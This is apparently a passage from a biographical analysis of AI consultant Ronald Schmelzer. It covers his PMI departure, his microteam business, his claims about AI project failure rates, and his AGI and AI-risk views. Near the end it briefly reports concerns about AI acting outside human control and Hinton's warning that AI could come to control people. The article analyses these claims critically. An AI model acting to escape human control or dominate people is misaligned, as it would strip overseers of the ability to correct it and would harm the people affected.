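Neither PMI nor Schmelzer seems to have announced his departure, so its date can only be inferred. He and Walch still co-hosted episode 512 of AI Today, on AI in charities, which came out on 9 July 2025. From 16 July until December, Walch was the only host named for most episodes in the podcast's listing. She had a co-host, possibly Schmelzer, on 27 August. Walch is now the only host named on PMI's page for the podcast.

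The change of host is weak evidence that Schmelzer had left PMI, because the show changed format in the same week. Until then, he and Walch had released weekly talks, usually under 15 minutes, on AI in industries from mining to restaurants. Afterwards, Walch interviewed a guest every two weeks for 20 or 30 minutes, which needs only one host. The pair may also have recorded the earlier talks well before releasing them.

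The article on PMI-CPMAI that Walch and Schmelzer published on 29 September 2025, the day before the new certificate appeared, is a better clue because it still gives Schmelzer's full PMI title. By April 2026 he was interviewing entrepreneurs on a new podcast as the founder of Scalebrate, and his current TechTarget biography lists no post at PMI. He therefore probably left between the end of September 2025 and April 2026, though he could have started Scalebrate while still at PMI. He has given no public reason for leaving, as far as the available record shows.

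CPMAI stayed with PMI. When PMI announced the Tradewinds listing in June 2026, it was Walch who spoke for the certificate.

### Scalebrate and the microteam

Scalebrate sells to very small companies and people who work alone. According to the TechTarget biography, it offers them content, a community and tools to help them grow using AI and automation. Schmelzer also publishes a newsletter and a podcast, both called Exponential Scale. In *The Five Stages of the Microteam Journey*, he promotes the community, the Scalebrate Hub, as "your team without the payroll".

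Schmelzer calls the kind of company he has in mind a "microteam." The notes to *Interview with Fabian Veit, CEO of Make*, an episode in which he talks to the head of an automation company, describe a team of one to five people who can operate like a company twenty times their size.

The advice on how to get there is sensible but fairly ordinary, and it would help a company of fifty people too. Exponential Scale's *Tiny Teams, Massive Impact* gives six principles, including "Automate before you hire" and a rule that every repeated task should have written instructions. For example, a two-person shop that gets fifty similar e-mails a day would write down its standard answers and have software draft the replies before considering hiring an assistant.

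In *Exponential Scale*, Schmelzer describes himself as a "3x exited founder", meaning that he has sold three companies, presumably ZapThink, Cognilytica and, if its cut-price sale counts, ChannelWave. The new podcast has a perfect score from three ratings on Apple's service, where AI Today had 155 ratings.

Many of his success stories don't fit the definition. In *What Can You Learn from 22 Microteam Success Stories?*, Schmelzer includes Craigslist, with about 50 employees, and OnlyFans, with 42 employees and $37.6 million in revenue per employee, which implies about $1.6 billion a year. Even if that is right, OnlyFans doesn't employ the people who make its content, so revenue per employee is a poor measure of how much work 42 people can do. The episode also includes Minecraft and Doom, games that came out long before today's AI tools.

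Cupkin, which makes children's sticker books, is a better example. Its co-founder, Max Kang, told Schmelzer in April 2026 that the company had only a few people, sold close to a million books a year and had eight-figure revenue (at least $10 million). That works out to at least a little over $10 a book, which is a believable price. Kang also said growth was at least 66% a year. If revenue is close to $10 million, it was about $6 million a year earlier.

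Kang supplied all of these figures, and none of them is profit. The company has to pay for printing, advertising and Amazon's fees. Kang also admitted having learned to read a profit-and-loss statement only three months before.

Cupkin also doesn't show that AI can replace hiring, because Kang credited the company's growth to selling one product through one channel, Amazon, and to using outside agencies in place of employees. People still do that work, but the agencies employ them. On AI, Kang said that Cupkin's artists were "untouchable". Cupkin is good evidence that a few people can run a company with large sales if they contract out enough of the work, but this was also true before AI.

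Another guest, Kyle Racki, was almost a counterexample. His software company, Proposify, grew from 3 people to 110, came within nine months of running out of cash and cut its staff to about 55. It now has annual recurring revenue of a little over $9 million, or roughly $165,000 per employee, less than a two-hundredth of the OnlyFans figure. Racki thought AI was useful for analytics and administration but overrated for writing text that nobody checks. Schmelzer deserves some credit for broadcasting this, since it doesn't help his sales pitch.

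Some of the podcast's advice matches Schmelzer's own history. Miko Matsumura, a venture capitalist who had worked with him in the ZapThink years, explained why small teams may not need venture capital. A founder whose company returns five times its investment can be financially secure for life. But turning $1 million into $5 million hardly matters to a $130 million fund, which is about the size of Matsumura's, so the fund will push the founder to gamble on something much bigger. ChannelWave took tens of millions from investors, while ZapThink apparently took nothing.

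### The 2011 forecast

When Schmelzer sold ZapThink in 2011, he told the local business press that small companies would dominate the years ahead. He gave three reasons: people who had lost their jobs would join small businesses, the public was turning against big corporations, and the government was promoting start-ups to revive the economy. All three reflected the aftermath of the financial crisis. Fifteen years later, he still draws much the same conclusion, but now because of AI.

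"Dominate" is too vague to test properly, but one of his own episodes has some relevant numbers. In June 2026 he and Donna Harris, who runs the start-up organisation Builders + Backers, discussed data from the Kauffman Foundation, which studies entrepreneurship. Americans are starting businesses at a record rate, but start-ups now create 5.3 jobs per 1,000 people, down 33% from a peak of 7.9 in 1997. Harris added that gig workers and one-person businesses inflate the count of start-ups.

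This is good for Scalebrate, because more tiny companies means more possible customers. It fits less well with the 2011 forecast that small businesses would take in the unemployed. Cupkin, Schmelzer's best example, also shows little sign of the backlash against big corporations, because it built its business on Amazon.

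## What has Schmelzer said about AI in Forbes, TechTarget and interviews?

Schmelzer has written about AI for TechTarget and Forbes as an outside contributor. Contributors can have a business interest in their subject, and Schmelzer was selling AI training for much of the time he wrote for these outlets.

TechTarget credits Schmelzer with 64 articles, the latest dated 30 September 2026. The 25 most recent go back to March 2020, so the other 39 presumably came out before then. Sixteen of the 25 appeared between March 2020 and August 2021, on subjects from tax preparation to farming, and only nine in the five years after that. Some of those nine may be updates of older articles, since an introduction to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is dated January 2025.

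His start at Forbes is harder to date. He was writing there by August 2022, and MIT News calls him a Forbes contributor in an undated item about his interview with MIT professor Luis Perez-Breva. In an interview that Pondering AI released on 20 November 2024, he said that he and Walch had a column there. It is therefore easy to credit him with her work, such as the article on whether another AI winter was coming.

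### Why AI projects fail

Schmelzer mainly argues that companies run AI projects like ordinary software projects, even though the two behave differently. Programmers decide what a website does, but an AI system's behavior depends largely on the data it learned from, so a good team with the latest technology can still get a bad result. He told Pondering AI that AI projects usually fail because companies lack good data or choose the wrong problem, such as one that doesn't need AI.

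He illustrated this with a story from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose team built a system to analyse radiology images. It worked very well at Stanford Hospital but failed at an older hospital down the street, which had an older machine and slightly different procedures. Schmelzer blamed the process, since the people and the technology were the same in both places, and suggested that the team should perhaps have started with the worse images. This is reasonable, although the difference between the hospitals was in the data. A better process would have helped only if it had led the team to ask early on where the system would be used and to get images from those places.

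In 2025 Schmelzer told The Digital Project Manager that data he needed was stuck in a system he couldn't get into. He said this "kills the whole AI project" if the project depends on that data. His remedy is CPMAI, in which a team checks its data before it buys any tools.

In the same interview he compared AI to an intern who started a week ago and has to deliver half the project's value. The manager can't fire the intern, but can't hand everything over either. It's a good comparison, and it explains why he wants so much testing. But he went on to say that consultancies use CPMAI to show they can give "a guaranteed result". He had just said that AI doesn't give guaranteed results, and no method of managing it can change that.

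### Where the 80% figure comes from

In his August 2022 Forbes article, Schmelzer cited failure rates of 60% to 80%. He later told Pondering AI that "80% of AI projects fail", the top of his earlier range, and named no source.

The figure is now usually linked to RAND, an American research institute that published a report on failed AI projects in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. They didn't measure how often projects fail, and the interviews couldn't have shown it. According to *AI Apocalypse*, an article about the report, RAND wrote "By some estimates, more than 80 percent". ITPro correctly said that RAND was citing other research, but changed "more than 80 percent" to "as many as 80%". TechSpot left out "by some estimates" and wrote that "a stunning 80% of all AI projects fail". It isn't clear whose estimates these were, and RAND's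 2024 report can't have been Schmelzer's source in 2022.

Measuring a real failure rate would require a list of projects, a definition of failure and someone to follow the projects to the end. The result depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a company starts ten AI projects, drops eight within a month because the data doesn't exist, and makes a lot of money from the other two. Counting every dropped project as a failure gives a failure rate of 80%. By CPMAI's standards the company has done well, because it stopped the bad projects before they became expensive. A company that follows Schmelzer's method could therefore have more "failures" than one that finishes everything it starts.

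Walch's examples in the Pondering AI interview are instead chatbots that failed after launch, so a count of abandoned projects would miss them. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer, and the airline lost the resulting case in small claims court. New York City's chatbot gave false information about tenancy law. AI projects may well fail often, but the 80% figure that people repeat is not a sound baseline.

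There is better evidence on a different question, whether AI adds to profits. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. They found that 37% said AI had contributed at least something to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

The survey asked about the profits of whole organisations, so the 63% that reported no effect can't be read as a failure rate for AI projects, although the figure would fall inside Schmelzer's 2022 range. The made-up retailer whose late-delivery model gained $3,000 a week would gain $156,000 a year, or about 0.3% of its profit if it makes $50 million. The project met its target, but a manager could easily say that AI had no effect on profit. A company with nine failed projects and one very profitable one would be among the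 37% that did report an effect. Even respondents who saw no effect on total profit reported financial gains in particular departments, and 80% of all respondents said AI had made them more productive.

The survey is more useful for testing another of Schmelzer's arguments, that companies gain little by adding AI to the way they already work. He told The Digital Project Manager that early online shops tried to imitate physical ones, with products on shelves, before anyone rethought what a shop needed to keep in stock. He also sorted workers into four groups: "sideliners" who avoid AI, "taskers" who use it for an occasional email, enthusiasts who keep trying new tools, and "leapers" who redesign their jobs around it. He thought only the leapers brought much change.

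Tinkoff and colleagues found a similar pattern among organisations. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits Schmelzer's argument but doesn't prove it. The group had only 92 people, companies already making money from AI may have been readier to reorganise around it, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganising.

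### Hype and AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for and interest in AI fall after inflated expectations. Walch described two in her Forbes article, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Winter Coming?*. Work stalled in the mid-1970s because computers were too weak, and again after the 1980s, when storage was too expensive for programs that needed a lot of data. The lesson was not to promise too much.

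Schmelzer doesn't seem to have published his own forecast of an AI winter, and he didn't pursue the subject when The Digital Project Manager's host brought up past winters. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported declining enthusiasm for AI that he might have recognised, with companies questioning what they got for their money and projects stuck in "pilot purgatory". This hadn't become a winter in corporate budgets by the following summer, when 60% of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year.

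When discussing AI hype, Schmelzer warns that most projects fail and that many self-described experts have only written some prompts ("So is my mom," he said of their expertise). He also says people need to hurry. He told Pondering AI that when project managers asked how AI would affect them in the next 5 to 10 years, he answered that they would be lucky to have "5 to 10 months". Both messages give people a reason to buy training, though he was open about his interest, telling The Digital Project Manager that from his "selfish" perspective everybody should get the CPMAI certificate.

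Ten months after that interview was September 2025. If Schmelzer meant that AI would soon change people's daily work, he was roughly right, judging by the 80% in McKinsey's survey who said it had made them more productive. He was too early if he meant that it would affect employment, since only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the previous year, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

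### The limits of machine understanding

Schmelzer uses a pyramid called DIKUW, for data, information, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, to explain what machines can't do. Each layer is harder to reach than the one below. The examples here are made up and describe a shop that sells umbrellas.

| Layer | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Data | The shop sold 40 umbrellas on Tuesday |
| Information | It rained on Tuesday, and sales were higher than on Monday |
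| Knowledge | Umbrellas sell well on rainy days, so tomorrow's forecast predicts tomorrow's sales |
| Understanding | People buy them to stay dry, so the pattern may fail if the shop moves into an underground station |
| Wisdom | The owner decides whether to raise prices during a storm |

Schmelzer puts machine learning at the knowledge layer of the pyramid. It finds patterns and applies them to new data, but in his view it doesn't understand them. Schmelzer didn't invent the pyramid. *Data-driven decision making* (2017), from the AI firm Satalia, uses the same five layers. Schmelzer and Walch consider the understanding layer critical and devoted an AI Today episode to it, but many versions of the pyramid leave it out.

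Language models produce text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Schmelzer told Pondering AI that a model treats the numbers in a sum as words, so asking it to do arithmetic is like looking up the answer in a very big dictionary. He also mentioned a well-known failure in which ChatGPT counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. He concluded from these examples that machines "probably will not be good" at critical thinking and common sense for a while.

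The strawberry test is weak evidence. Language models receive text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, so they can miscount letters simply because they don't receive them one by one. Schmelzer acknowledged that OpenAI's newer o1 model had supposedly fixed the problem by reasoning in steps, which he took as a sign that the extra layer was needed. But if counting the letters correctly shows understanding, machines had already begun to reach that layer when he spoke, and if it doesn't, the earlier mistakes showed little either. He needed a test that could distinguish understanding from very good pattern matching, and he didn't offer one.

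His practical advice is sounder. He wants people to check what they put into a model and what comes out, which makes sense for any system that is sometimes wrong, whether or not it understands anything.

### Artificial general intelligence in 2021

Schmelzer had made a broader version of this argument in two TechTarget articles in February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. Both are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. In the first, *Artificial general intelligence examples remain out of reach*, he wrote that researchers were at least "a breakthrough or two" away. Even normal conversation and basic common sense were beyond the systems of the time.

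He was inconsistent about how long it would take. He had "no doubt" that many decades of research lay ahead, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that "we just don't know" and that some people expected the breakthrough within a few years.

He also borrowed a way of classifying research from Carlos Perez, an AI researcher. Part of it separates functionalist attempts, which explain intelligence with a few capabilities, from enactivist ones, which combine many. Schmelzer described the large models of "OpenMind", presumably OpenAI, as both, although the two are opposite ends of the same scale. He named GPT-3 among the systems attracting attention, and later models of that kind soon made conversation with computers ordinary. But he concluded that any of the approaches might work, so he gave readers in 2021 no indication of which one to watch.

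The second article, TechTarget's *Artificial general intelligence in business holds promise*, lists what companies could do with AGI. Schmelzer expected chatbots that could hold long conversations, assistants that worked in any number of languages, and software that could classify things without special training.

Language models now do much of this. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out several steps on their own. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it with AI coding tools. Schmelzer had expected such abilities to come with AGI, but companies got many of them earlier, in products that are rarely sold as AGI.

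He also predicted that companies with AGI would still employ people alongside it, because earlier technology had moved workers to more valuable tasks. This is the weakest part of the article. Workers could move to those tasks because earlier machines couldn't do them, but AGI could by Schmelzer's own definition, so he needed another reason for his prediction.

### Danger from AI

The second article briefly mentions people who fear "superintelligent" AI near the end, then returns to the benefits. Schmelzer said more about danger in the 2025 interview with The Digital Project Manager. The CPMAI course had long covered fears of job losses, superintelligence and bad people misusing AI. It also had a short note on power ending up in a few hands, which he said the founders had always "glossed over". He now thought this might be the bigger danger. He had American politics in mind and mentioned an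 unnamed person using the technology on government employees.

He worried about concentrated power first because a small group of people could soon control the data, the models and the money, whereas superintelligence didn't exist yet. He doesn't seem to think superintelligence would be safe, though. He had told Pondering AI that superintelligence and machines acting outside human control would benefit nobody except, perhaps, the people who wanted them, and he saw "some psychopathy" in wanting them. The two dangers could also arrive together, since the companies with the most data and computing power are the most likely to build superintelligence.

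To counter the concentration of power that worried him, he proposed "personal empowerment", in which people use AI to become more capable and less dependent on institutions. He has since made a business of similar advice for microteams. The advice may well help the people who follow it, but it does little about the concentration of power, because someone who relies on ChatGPT to become independent still depends on OpenAI.

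In an interview with Pondering AI, he called facial recognition neutral, with good and bad uses. He asked whether people can opt out of AI, whether they can dispute a bad hiring recommendation, and whether any human is accountable for it. He also complained that people act as if AI had no environmental impact while Google and Microsoft were paying for nuclear power to run it.

Schmelzer covered the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 as a reporter, so the views in that coverage are the speakers' and not necessarily his. Ai4 lists *Geoff Hinton Warns Humanity's Future May Depend On AI 'Motherly Instincts'* and *Fei-Fei Li Challenges Silicon Valley's Obsession With AGI* among its press coverage. Both appear to be Schmelzer's Forbes articles, though the list doesn't name authors. Each headline attributes its claim to the speaker. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for early work on AI, and Li is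 a Stanford computer scientist.

Hinton's warning was much stronger than anything Schmelzer said in the two interviews. Shibu (2025) reported Hinton's prediction that AI could one day control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old. To prevent this, Hinton proposed building AI with "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even after becoming much more intelligent than they are.

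Schmelzer gave no estimate of the risk of human extinction in either interview or in the 2021 articles, and he didn't support or oppose any particular law. He asked Pondering AI's listeners to consider whether there are rules in place for AI, but didn't say what the rules should be. Hinton has been clearer, saying in April 2025 that big companies were lobbying for less regulation and that the public had to press governments to act (Rogelberg, 2025). Schmelzer also distrusts big companies, but he told The Digital Project Manager that it was hard to have faith in governments too, and that people had better have faith in themselves.
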